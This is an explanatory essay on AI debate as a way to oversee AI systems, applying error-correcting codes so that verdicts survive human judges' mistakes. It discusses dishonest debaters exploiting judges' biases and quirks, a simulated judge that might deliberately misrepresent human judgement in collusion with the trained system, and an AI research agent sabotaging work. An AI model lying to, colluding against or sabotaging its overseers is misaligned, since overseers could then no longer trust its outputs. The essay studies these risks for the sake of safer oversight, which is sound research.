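# Error-correcting redundancy in AI debate: designing arguments that survive human mistakes

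## Debate, human judges and error-correcting codes

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks that are too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a small question that the judge can answer, and that answer settles the original question, so the judge does not have to work through the whole problem.

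People get small questions wrong too. Communications engineers have long handled errors with error-correcting codes, in which a sender adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some of its symbols have changed. Whether an argument put before human judges can be made robust in the same way is an open research question. The verdict would have to stay right when some of the human answers are wrong, even if an opponent picks which ones. No complete construction exists, though several parts of one do.

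### Debating a contract

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic rules. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. The method works only if lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

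*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal contracts as a motivating example. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage of a machine-drafted contract has to be right, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for one training example is far too expensive. Suppose the contract has 1,024 clauses. Alice, the first debater, claims that all of them are acceptable, and Bob, the second, claims that at least one is not. Bob has to say which half of the contract contains the bad clause, then which quarter, and so on until one clause is left after ten choices. A lawyer reads that clause and decides whether it is acceptable. If the whole contract is sound, the last clause will be sound whatever Bob chooses, and Alice wins. If the contract has a flaw, Bob can lead the lawyer to it, provided that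 Bob can find it. In an *obfuscated argument*, neither debater can find the flaw.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number and how many lie in each half of the range, Bob names the half where the count is wrong, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge adds a few figures along the way and checks whether that last number is prime. In both examples, the full reason for the verdict is a tree of claims and sub-claims far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows one path down it. A human directly answers the questions at the bottom of the tree, called leaf questions.

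### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Two other proposals from 2018 have the same tree structure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, in which a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the model being trained, and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to imitate this combined system, so the person can give it harder subquestions in the next round. The copies answer independently, whereas a debater has a position to defend. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. A hand-written program split the questions instead of a person, so the experiments give no evidence about how well people decompose real questions.

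Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, which they regard as an instance of amplification. An agent trained on a narrow task helps the user judge the next agent, whose task is broader. For example, a user training a system to write fantasy novels would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters, each trained with human feedback on its own easier task. Leike and colleagues left open whether an early assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in later agents, or whether ensembles of agents and a deliberate search for errors could reduce them. This is close to the problem that error-correcting codes address, because the effect of a wrong answer near the bottom of the tree depends on how the levels above handle it.

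### The computation M and the human oracle H

Complexity theorists describe these methods with two objects. One is an expensive computation M, the full procedure that would give a safe answer if somebody could afford to run it. For the contract, M might consist of having lawyers examine every clause and then combining their opinions according to written instructions. The other object is a human oracle H. An oracle in this sense is a black box: M can put a question to it and get an answer in one step, but nobody can open the box and inspect how it arrives at its answers. M(H) denotes the result of running M with H answering the leaf questions. In the contract,

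M(H) = H(x₁) AND H(x₂) AND … AND H(x₁₀₂₄),

where xᵢ is the question whether clause i is acceptable.

H may be one person, a panel, or a model that predicts what people would say. Irving and colleagues expected such models to judge most debates, because human time is expensive. H may also answer the same question differently on different days, in which case each question has a probability distribution over answers.

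A debate protocol lets a judge learn M(H) without running all of M. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* sets out the simplest version. Alice writes down the whole execution of M, including a prediction of every answer that H would give. Bob then points to one step that he claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking H at most one question, and Alice wins if the step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of human answers can stay constant however long the computation becomes, and that the honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more time than M.

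The judge has to read very little of what the debaters write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates and shows that the judge needs to read only log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. Alice writes the value of every gate, and Bob uses log₂(s) bits to name one of them. The judge then reads that gate's output and its two inputs, which are one bit each. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total.

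All of these theorems take H as given. They guarantee that the verdict matches M(H), but the designer has to make sure that M(H) is right. In the contract example, M returns "safe" only if H approves all 1,024 clauses, so one false alarm is enough to make M(H) wrong. The debate will reproduce this error, because Bob can win by pointing at the one harmless clause that alarms lawyers. Conversely, if the contract has one bad clause and H finds it acceptable, Bob has nothing to point at, and the verdict is "safe".

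Making mistakes rare helps less than one might hope. If H gave false alarms on 1 per cent of sound clauses, independently of one another, the chance of at least one among 1,024 would be above 99.99 per cent, and Bob would only have to know where it was. He can get much of that knowledge from training. In the 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters predict H's answers from what they have learned about human judgement, and a debater that can predict H's correct answers can presumably predict some of the wrong ones too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One of its key assumptions is good human input, meaning that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough over the questions that judges actually receive.

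In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, debate made a judge more accurate, but the remaining errors clustered where a liar could exploit them. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater revealed three pixels each, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. With random pixels, the errors were spread more or less haphazardly across the digits, whereas the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a quirk of the game, which let the debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a gap in the drawing. Human judges will have quirks of their own, which a dishonest debater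 could exploit in a similar way.

### What an error-correcting code does

An error-correcting code assigns to each message a longer string, its codeword. Here is a complete code for messages of two bits:

| Message | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 00 | 00000 |
| 01 | 01101 |
| 10 | 10110 |
| 11 | 11011 |

The first two symbols of each codeword are the message itself. The third is their parity (1 if exactly one of them is 1, otherwise 0), and the last two repeat the message. The *rate* of a code is the message length divided by the codeword length, here 2/5, and a low rate means a lot of redundancy. The *distance* is the smallest fraction of positions in which two different codewords differ. Any two of the four codewords above differ in three or four of the five positions, so the distance is 3/5.

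Suppose the sender transmits 01101 and noise flips the first symbol. The receiver sees 11101, which differs from 01101 in one position, from 11011 in two, from 10110 in three and from 00000 in four. Choosing the nearest codeword recovers the message 01. More generally, suppose any two codewords differ in at least d positions and noise changes e symbols. The received string then differs from the transmitted codeword in e positions and from every other codeword in at least d − e, since otherwise two codewords would differ in fewer than d positions. The transmitted codeword is therefore the nearest one whenever e < d − e, or e < d/2. With d = 3, the receiver can correct any single error.

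An opponent who is allowed two errors can defeat this code. Flipping the first and fourth symbols of 01101 produces 11111, which is only one position away from 11011, so the receiver decodes the message as 11.

Sending each bit three times would also give codewords that differ in at least three positions, but it takes six symbols instead of five. The five-symbol code saves a symbol because its parity symbol depends on both message bits. Longer codes rely heavily on such symbols, and some allow *local decoding*, the recovery of one message symbol from a few positions of the codeword.

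The lecture notes *Introduction to Coding Theory* trace this distance-based view of codes to a 1950 paper by Richard Hamming and contrast it with Claude Shannon's probabilistic theory, which suits random errors. Hamming's approach suits the worst case, in which an adversary can place a limited number of errors anywhere. Debate needs this kind of guarantee because a debater chooses where the argument ends.

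### Where the redundancy could go

For debate, the question is whether a designer can arrange M and the protocol that checks it so that the verdict stays correct whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers is wrong, no matter which ones. This fraction is measured over a stated distribution of questions. The designer could add redundancy to the human's answers, the debaters' written argument, or the computation that combines the answers.

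Redundancy is easiest to add to the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Irving and colleagues had already raised the idea of a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. This is the repetition code applied to people, and it reduces random error. If three lawyers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a clause, their majority has a 2.8 per cent chance of misjudging it. Repetition doesn't reduce systematic error. If the wording of the clause misleads all lawyers alike, the majority is wrong whenever any one of them would be.

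The written argument has more room for redundancy. Alice could encode the execution of M with so many cross-checks that a false conclusion would force inconsistencies throughout the text, not just at one step. Computer scientists know how to write such proofs for problems with exact mathematical definitions. Under the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a verifier can meaningfully check an encoded solution by reading three bits of it at random. But H's answers come from outside the mathematics, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary black box.

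Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when at most a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) state this condition in terms of a cheater, who must get at least an ε fraction of the oracle answers wrong to reach a false conclusion while keeping every other step valid. They note, crediting Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, that without robustness one incorrect answer can change the outcome even when every ordinary step is valid, and a verifier who checks only a few answers may well miss it.

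The contract example so far is about as fragile as a computation can be, since one "no" outweighs 1,023 "yes" answers. Replacing AND with a majority rule would make it robust but would also change the question, because a contract with a thousand good clauses and one ruinous clause is not safe to sign. A designer would have to reach the original conclusion by overlapping routes. To find out whether the supplier can leave without notice, M could ask about the termination clause, the notice clause and an imagined dispute, then take the majority answer. Because the routes use different questions, this redundancy can in principle correct a systematic error, which repeating the same question cannot. It fails if people make related mistakes across the routes.

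Even a robust M does not protect the last step of the debate from human error. Suppose M tolerates a hundred wrong answers, and Alice's transcript correctly predicts all of H's usual answers, including the mistaken ones. Bob challenges one prediction, and the lawyer who checks it mistakenly gives an answer that H would hardly ever give. Under the three-step protocol, Alice then loses, no matter how many other answers support the conclusion. The remedy is to ask again or ask more people, so a complete design probably needs redundancy in this final check as well as in M.

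## Stating which human mistakes must be tolerated

Before adding redundancy, a designer needs an error model, which is a statement of the human mistakes that the verdict has to survive.

### Random errors, systematic errors and worst-case placement

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human oracle as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over the set of answers Y. Asking a question once draws one answer from its distribution. A random error is an unlucky draw, so it can be remedied by drawing more often. If 60 per cent of lawyers would judge a clause correctly, a majority vote among about 130 randomly chosen lawyers is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If only 51 per cent would, the same reliability requires about 13,500 lawyers.

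If only 49 per cent of people would judge a claim correctly, the error is systematic, and a bigger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, studies one such bias in people who evaluate AI outputs. UK AISI's companion agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, adds that judges' biases are highly correlated over time and from one judge to another. Waiting a week or hiring a new panel is therefore unlikely to remove them.

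Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, called for a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or being manipulated. Some of these conditions cause mostly random errors, while manipulation can cause errors in a direction the manipulator chose. The "question" x in the notation therefore has to include everything the judge sees, including the debaters' wording, because a change of wording may change the answer. Theorists also usually treat the oracle as a fixed function whose answer to one query does not depend on earlier queries, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does. A judge in the sixth hour of reading contracts fits that assumption badly, because fatigue from earlier queries can affect later answers.

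Adversarial placement means that the designer does not know where the errors are, though the debaters may. Nobody needs to have planted the errors, which may come from ordinary psychology.

### A limit on the share of wrong answers

Irving starts from a machine N that would be safe if H made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people because they make too many. The aim is to find an assumption G about people, and then to change the debate protocol or rebuild N as a sturdier machine M, so that the result is safe whenever G is true. Irving's candidate for G is

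Pr_{x∼μ}[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε.

Under this assumption, people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution μ. The assumption does not specify which ones. Irving sets aside errors whose location is known, hoping that designers can deal with them by other means. Since H gives a distribution over answers, we also need to define "wrong". A simple definition is that H is wrong on a question when its most common answer is wrong, with repeated sampling used to handle the remaining noise.

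The ε in this assumption differs from the ε in Chen and colleagues' definition of a robust computation, which limits the fraction of wrong answers among the questions used in that computation. Suppose μ gives equal weight to ten million questions about contract clauses, and ε is 1 per cent. Irving's assumption then allows 100,000 wrong answers, which could include the answers about all 1,024 clauses of the contract under debate. Chen and colleagues' definition allows only ten wrong answers among those 1,024. A computation that tolerates ten errors may therefore still fail under Irving's assumption, so the designer also has to know how the questions used in the computation relate to μ.

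### Which questions the limit is measured on

Irving considers two choices for μ. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the leaves of the argument.

People have practice with questions from the natural distribution, but its exact form may be unknown. Developers can always determine the induced distribution from the behaviour of the trained debaters. However, it exists only after training and can shift whenever the debaters learn a new tactic, so a measurement of human accuracy on it may soon be out of date. With either distribution, it remains an assumption that people err on at most an ε fraction of questions.

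The two distributions can be very far apart. Let E be the set of questions that people get wrong, and let ν be the distribution of leaf questions in actual debates. If no question is more than κ times as likely under ν as under μ, then

ν(E) = Σ_{x∈E} ν(x) ≤ κ · Σ_{x∈E} μ(x) ≤ κε.

If ε is 1 per cent, up to half of the leaf answers can be wrong at κ = 50, and all of them can be wrong at κ = 100. The debaters reach this bound if they ask every question in E κ times as often and the others less often. At κ = 50, the questions outside E become only about half as common, so half of the leaf questions would still look like an ordinary sample. To keep the leaf error rate at or below 5 per cent with κ = 50, people could be wrong on no more than 0.1 per cent of μ.

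A designer can keep κ low by choosing the questions at random. Some locally decodable codes do something similar through *smooth* decoding, which spreads the queries evenly over the codeword. Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with an image classifier as the oracle and random views of a digit as the questions, but they note that debating agents would have chosen the views adversarially. Debate needs few questions because Bob can go straight to the one he thinks will decide the matter, and this freedom also raises κ.

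κ is also hard to determine. A leaf question may be a paragraph that nobody has ever asked, so its probability under everyday use is practically zero, which makes the ratio enormous and the bound useless. The designer would have to sort questions into kinds, compare how common each kind is, and also assume that the debaters cannot pick out the harder examples within a kind.

Irving concludes that a low human error rate on the natural distribution of questions is not enough to make debate safe, because if the leaf questions are very different from that distribution, most of them could fall in the ε fraction that people get wrong.

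### Letting the opponent rewrite answers

In Irving's protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also has a limited power to overrule the human.

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which labels every possible question 0 or 1.
2. The classifier may give the label 1 to at most an ε fraction of questions: Pr_{x∼μ}[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε.
3. Alice and Bob hold the debate. When it calls for H(x), the human answer stands if R(x) = 0. If R(x) = 1, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

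Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to an ε fraction of errors. No rewrite Bob is allowed to make can overturn such an argument, and if Alice has none, Bob can overturn any argument she offers. Strictly speaking, because Bob commits to R before Alice argues, she needs only *some* argument that survives for each permitted R. The two conditions are equivalent if she may combine several arguments into one and win when any of them holds.

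Letting one side falsify the human's answers can protect a debate against human error. Suppose Irving's assumption holds and Alice's statement is false. Bob can pick the classifier that fires exactly on E, the questions people get wrong, and restore the correct answers. N then runs on correct answers and rejects the statement. Alice therefore cannot win with a false statement against a perfect Bob, even though the judge never learns which human answers were wrong.

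This protection makes true statements harder to defend. People may already have answered an ε fraction of the questions wrongly, and Bob may corrupt another ε fraction. To guarantee that Alice wins when the statement is true, her argument must survive errors in a 2ε fraction of the answers. Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two, since their distance must be more than twice the fraction of errors they correct.

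An example shows how much redundancy this takes. Suppose lawyers work from a list of 250 standard questions, μ gives each one the same weight, and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob may reject two questions. Alice wants to show that the supplier cannot leave without notice, and she relies on the majority answer to several relevant questions. If she uses three, Bob rewrites two and wins. If she uses five, she keeps a majority of three if the lawyers answered all five correctly. But the lawyers may get two other questions wrong, making four wrong answers in total, so she needs nine questions to be sure of a majority.

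The original contract argument joins 1,024 clauses with AND, so if a single clause question weighs less than ε, Bob can change one answer to "unacceptable" and prevent Alice from proving that a sound contract is sound. If she argues instead that a contract contains a bad clause, and it has only one, Bob can defeat her by changing the answer about that clause. A loss for Alice therefore shows only that her case is not robust. To establish that her statement is false, the designer would have to run a second debate in which she argues for the opposite, and she may lose that one too. If she does, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but of little help in deciding whether to sign.

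The rewriting rule also limits what debaters can gain by concentrating on strange questions. If μ is the natural distribution, strange questions have little weight, so Bob can reject many of them within his limit. If Bob plays perfectly, a dishonest Alice gains nothing by steering towards them. But an honest Alice who needs unusual questions also loses, which makes debate less useful for the novel problems on which people most want AI advice.

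### Keeping the classifier in a snapshot

A full list of R's labels would be far too long to write down or check, yet Bob has to commit to R in advance. If he could decide as each question came up, he would reject whichever one the debate ended on.

Irving proposes using a saved copy of Bob as the classifier. The idea comes from *cross-examination*, a form of debate that uses snapshots of a debater's earlier state. According to UK AISI, Barnes and Christiano proposed it in 2020 after finding that debaters could win by using ambiguous language. In Irving's version, the system saves the copy, called Cliff, once the top-level question is known. To find out whether R fires on a question y, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject y. The system restores Cliff from the snapshot after each query, so Cliff doesn't remember earlier queries. Alice and Bob both continue from a point after the snapshot,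 so they can know what Cliff will do. During the debate, Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The judge checks the limit on rejections by drawing questions from μ and counting how many Cliff rejects. This requires no human answers, and if the true rate is 1 per cent, 10,000 draws estimate it with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. But the judge needs a way to draw from μ, which is a problem if μ is a natural distribution that nobody knows well.

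The resets are essential. Guan and colleagues analyse resets in a protocol with one AI prover, where the verifier restores a saved state before each query so that no answer can depend on the other queries. Their guarantee fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier does not rewind. If Cliff could keep notes in such storage, it might reject few questions during the check and many during the debate. If the model behaves randomly, the saved state must also include its source of random numbers. Guan and colleagues leave the work of saving and restoring out of their analysis, although each restore of a real model means copying its state. UK AISI points out that experiments with human debaters can only approximate these resets, because nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind.

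Irving leaves three difficulties open. One is that Cliff has to plan a lot in advance, because the snapshot must already contain a policy for rejecting questions anywhere in an argument before it is made. For a long contract, Cliff might have to anticipate most of the dispute before Alice writes anything.

Building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree might help, but Irving does not know how to do this, because different branches can ask overlapping questions. Suppose a designer gives half of ε to the first half of the contract and half to the second. Both halves depend on whether the definition of "material breach" is clear. If the Cliff for the first half rejects that question and the Cliff for the second half accepts it, the same question gets two different answers in one argument, and no single set of human errors corresponds to both answers. It is also unclear how much of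 each half's allowance the shared question should use up.

The remaining difficulty is that the result about robust arguments assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If Alice and Bob are limited in size, such as small circuits, the equilibrium can only account for sets of errors that have an efficient description, and human mistakes may not have one. Irving's intuition, stated without confidence, is that one can still prove something meaningful in this case.

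### Measuring ε, and the halting oracle

Wei Dai, in a comment on Irving's post, asked how anyone would set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to check people's answers against. Even when correct answers are known, verifying a small error rate takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that people err on less than 1 per cent of μ, a researcher needs them to answer about 300 randomly drawn questions without a mistake. For 0.1 per cent, the figure is about 3,000.

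Irving replied that there are roughly two options. The first is to compare the ordinary judges with a team that has more expertise and time, which sometimes gives better answers. If μ is known, this comparison gives some information about ε, but it misses any mistake the team shares with the ordinary judges, and the correlated biases that UK AISI describes make such mistakes likely. The second is for developers to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing" but expects to need it for many safety parameters. This method gives the largest error allowance under which the system remains useful, but people's real error rate could still be higher.

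Dai's other objection replaces the human with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. No real algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose the debate is about whether a program T stops, and μ is uniform over programs. Alice cannot prove the answer herself, so she must rely on the oracle. Bob picks a classifier that rejects every query relevant to T. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, so with ε at 1 per cent he may reject about 10²⁸ of them. That is surely more than he needs, so Alice loses even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

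Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy is, and asked whether Bob really chooses the classifier after seeing the question. He does in the snapshot protocol, because the system saves Cliff only after the question is known. In his reply, Irving discussed how to set ε but did not address the halting example.

The example seems to apply to people fairly directly. Questions about one particular contract are a tiny share of all the questions lawyers answer, so under a broad μ Bob could reject every one of them. A designer could avoid this by measuring errors separately for each contract, over the questions that an argument about it might use. An allowance of 1 per cent would then let Bob reject about ten of 1,024 clauses, and an argument with enough redundancy could survive that. But limiting errors on every contract requires a much stronger assumption about people. Suppose lawyers misjudge every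 clause in one contract out of a hundred, perhaps because it comes from an unfamiliar legal system, and make no mistakes in the others. Their overall error rate of 1 per cent satisfies the broad assumption, but their 100 per cent error rate on that one contract violates the stronger one.

Dai also asked what kinds of question have robust arguments at all. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is human judgement. They argue that people make mistakes anyway, so an output doesn't mean much if changing a few of their answers would reverse it. That is a good reason to want robust arguments, but it does not show that hard questions have them.

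### Human input in the debate safety case

Irving wrote the post partly because the debate safety case and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In the safety case, Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work. One of the main steps is the claim that debate training rewards correct answers. To support it, they compare the trained system with a compute-intensive procedure, M, that would produce every argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges assess each path. The system must give nearly the same outputs as M, and those outputs must be true. The second requirement depends on good human input.

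Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. This is reasonable for a reward signal that averages over many debates, although one random error can still decide an individual debate. They need two limits on systematic error, one on how often human judgements are wrong and one on how often the simulated judge disagrees with the humans. These limits add together, so if people are wrong on 1 per cent of a distribution and the simulation disagrees with them on another 1 per cent, the simulated judge can be wrong on 2 per cent. At κ = 25, that is enough for half of the leaf answers to be wrong.

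Evidence for the first limit would come from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare human judgements with known answers, but the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify. For those, researchers could check whether judgements look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, but these checks could miss unknown biases. Buhl and colleagues also list the acceptable level of systematic error as an open problem. For the simulated judge, they worry most that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, possibly in collusion with the system in training. Developers might rule this out by showing that the judge model is incapable of such deception, but that argument may not work for a very capable judge.

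Some design choices in the safety case reduce its dependence on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, because they expect less systematic bias there. They also accept that the agent will sometimes give wrong answers. They have no good way to tell where human judging fails, so they treat every remaining error as if it led to the worst possible outcome, and argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the error rate allows. That argument limits the damage from wrong outputs, but it still requires them to be rare, and a low human error rate does not ensure this if M is as fragile as the original contract argument.

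Even so, Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Among other improvements, they suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased, which is close to what Bob's classifier does. UK AISI lists a similar idea as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, in which one AI breaks a claim into subclaims and the other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. The problem is to find a version of the protocol in which the estimator can prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias.

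## What locally decodable codes offer and what they cost

In an ordinary debate, Bob chooses which question the human answers, so he can pick one that people get wrong. A locally decodable code limits this choice. Bob can still choose the disputed clause, and an adversary can still choose which answers are wrong, but the judge learns about the clause by asking a few randomly chosen questions whose answers together reveal it.

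Saraogi (2026), in *Improved Subexponential Upper Bounds for 3-Restricted Matching Vector Families*, gives the standard definition. A code C turns a message x of k symbols into a codeword of n symbols. It is locally decodable with q queries, corruption δ and failure probability η if some randomised decoder reads at most q positions and satisfies

Pr[the decoder, reading y, outputs xᵢ] ≥ 1 − η

for every message x, every index i and every string y that differs from C(x) in at most δn positions. The probability comes only from the decoder's own random choices. The adversary fixes y knowing how the decoder works, but not how its coins will fall. In a debate, δ corresponds to the error fraction ε, measured with equal weight on every position of the codeword.

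### Why repetition fails

Suppose m lawyers judge each of the k = 1,024 clauses in the contract. The codeword is the list of all km answers, and the decoder for clause i takes the majority of the m answers about it. This works well against independent random errors, since a panel whose size grows with the logarithm of k can protect all the clauses at once. An adversary, however, needs to change only about m/2 answers about one clause, which is a fraction

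(m/2) / (km) = 1/(2k)

of the codeword, or about 0.05 per cent. The m cancels, so a larger panel doesn't raise this fraction.

Reed-Solomon codes avoid the weakness by treating the message as a curve and storing extra points on it. They resist targeted damage because the information needed to correct any error is distributed across the whole encoded message (Quanta Magazine, 2024). But a decoder has to read at least k symbols to recover a single one. For the contract, that would mean 1,024 human answers per verdict, so the debate would save no human effort.

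### The Hadamard code

The Hadamard code resists targeted errors with only two queries. Its codeword has one position for every subset of the k message bits, and the symbol there is the parity of the bits in that subset. For the message 101, the codeword is:

| Subset | none | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

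To recover bit i, the decoder picks a random subset A and reads its parity. It then adds i to A, or removes i if A already contains it, and reads the parity of the new subset. The two parities differ exactly when bit i is 1. For bit 2, the parities agree in all four such pairs, including {1} and {1,2}, so bit 2 is 0.

If an adversary flips one of the eight symbols, one of the four pairs for each bit gives the wrong result. Corrupting 1/8 of the symbols therefore makes decoding fail with probability 1/4. In general, each of the two subsets is uniformly random on its own, so each has at most a δ chance of falling on a corrupted position. The chance that at least one does is at most 2δ.

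With δ at 5 per cent, decoding fails at most 10 per cent of the time. The decoder can run three times with fresh subsets and take the majority answer, which lowers the failure probability to at most 2.8 per cent. The runs fail independently because the subsets are random, even when the errors are systematic. A panel of three lawyers achieves the same only if their errors are independent.

The drawback is that the encoding is very long. It needs a position for each of the 2ᵏ subsets, so 20 message bits need 1,048,576 positions, and the number of positions for 1,024 clauses has 309 digits. A typical position would also require a lawyer to judge whether the number of acceptable clauses in a list of about 500 is odd, which is impractical.

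### Reed-Muller codes and random lines

Reed-Muller codes offer a range of trade-offs between codeword length and number of queries. They use polynomials in v variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime p. The encoder finds a polynomial f of degree at most d whose values at k chosen points are the message symbols, and the codeword lists the value of f at all pᵛ points. Such a polynomial has (v+d)!/(v!d!) coefficients, so it can encode that many message symbols.

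To recover the value at a point a, the decoder picks a random direction b and reads f at a + b, a + 2b, and so on up to a + (d+1)b. Along this line f becomes a polynomial in one variable, still of degree at most d, and d + 1 values determine it completely. The decoder reconstructs it and works out its value at a. When d = 2, the whole procedure is one formula:

f(a) = 3f(a + b) − 3f(a + 2b) + f(a + 3b), modulo p.

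If p is at least d + 2, each point is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that at least one point lands on a corrupted position is at most (d+1)δ.

The table below shows this for a 1,024-bit message, using the smallest prime that fits each degree. The last column shows how much corruption the decoder can tolerate while still guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one third.

| Code | Positions | Queries | Distance | Corruption tolerated |
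|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 3 copies | 3,072 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Reed-Muller, v = 2, d = 44, p = 47 | 2,209 | 45 | 6% | 0.7% |
| Reed-Muller, v = 3, d = 17, p = 19 | 6,859 | 18 | 11% | 1.9% |
| Reed-Muller, v = 4, d = 11, p = 13 | 28,561 | 12 | 15% | 2.8% |
| Reed-Muller, v = 11, d = 4, p = 7 | 2 billion | 5 | 43% | 6.7% |
| Reed-Muller, v = 44, d = 2, p = 5 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 3 | 60% | 11% |
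| Hadamard | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2 | 50% | 17% |

The two-variable code is shorter than the repetition code, which stores three copies of every answer. It tolerates 16 wrong positions anywhere, while two wrong answers can make the repetition code fail. However, its decoder has to read 45 positions instead of three, and each position holds one of 47 values instead of a yes or no.

A decoder that reads more points on the line can tolerate much more corruption. With only d + 1 points, a single wrong value spoils the result. Suppose the designer keeps two variables and degree 44 but uses p = 97, which gives 9,409 positions. The decoder now reads all 96 other points on the line. Two different polynomials of degree 44 disagree on at least 52 of those points, so the nearest polynomial is the right one as long as fewer than 26 values are wrong. On average, 96δ values are wrong, so by Markov's inequality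 the chance of 26 or more is at most 96δ/26, or about 3.7δ. At a failure probability of one third, this decoder tolerates 9 per cent corruption, compared with 0.7 per cent before, and makes about twice as many queries.

### Smooth decoding

The Hadamard and Reed-Muller decoders both work because they are *smooth*, meaning that no position is much more likely to be read than any other. If the decoder reads each position with probability at most c/n, and an adversary corrupts δn positions, the chance of reading a corrupted one is at most δn · c/n = cδ. For the Hadamard code c is 2, and for the basic Reed-Muller line decoder it is d + 1. For each query taken separately, the ratio κ from the previous section is 1, whichever clause Bob disputes.

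The queries are not independent of each other, because anyone who knows the disputed clause and the Hadamard decoder's first subset can work out the second. If an adversary could see the first query before choosing what to corrupt, it could spoil the decoding with one change. A debate that used such a code would therefore need Bob to commit to his rewriting classifier before the judge draws any random questions, and would need each human answer to be independent of the earlier ones.

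Katz and Trevisan showed in 2000 that every locally decodable code has a smooth decoder. Since a decoder reads only q positions, fewer than δn positions can each have a probability above q/(δn) of being read. An adversary could corrupt all of these, so the decoder has to succeed without relying on them. Replacing every read of these positions with a zero therefore gives a working decoder that is smooth with c = q/δ.

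### How short a code can be

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on length. If a code survives corruption δ, it must contain on the order of n separate groups of q positions that help to reveal each message symbol. If there were far fewer groups, an adversary could corrupt every position in them. Take an uncorrupted codeword and keep each position with probability r. Each group survives intact with probability r^q, so when r is around n^(−1/q), at least one group for a typical symbol has a good chance of surviving. About rn = n^(1−1/q) positions then carry most of the information in the message. Since k bits of information need about k positions, n must be at least about k^(q/(q−1)).

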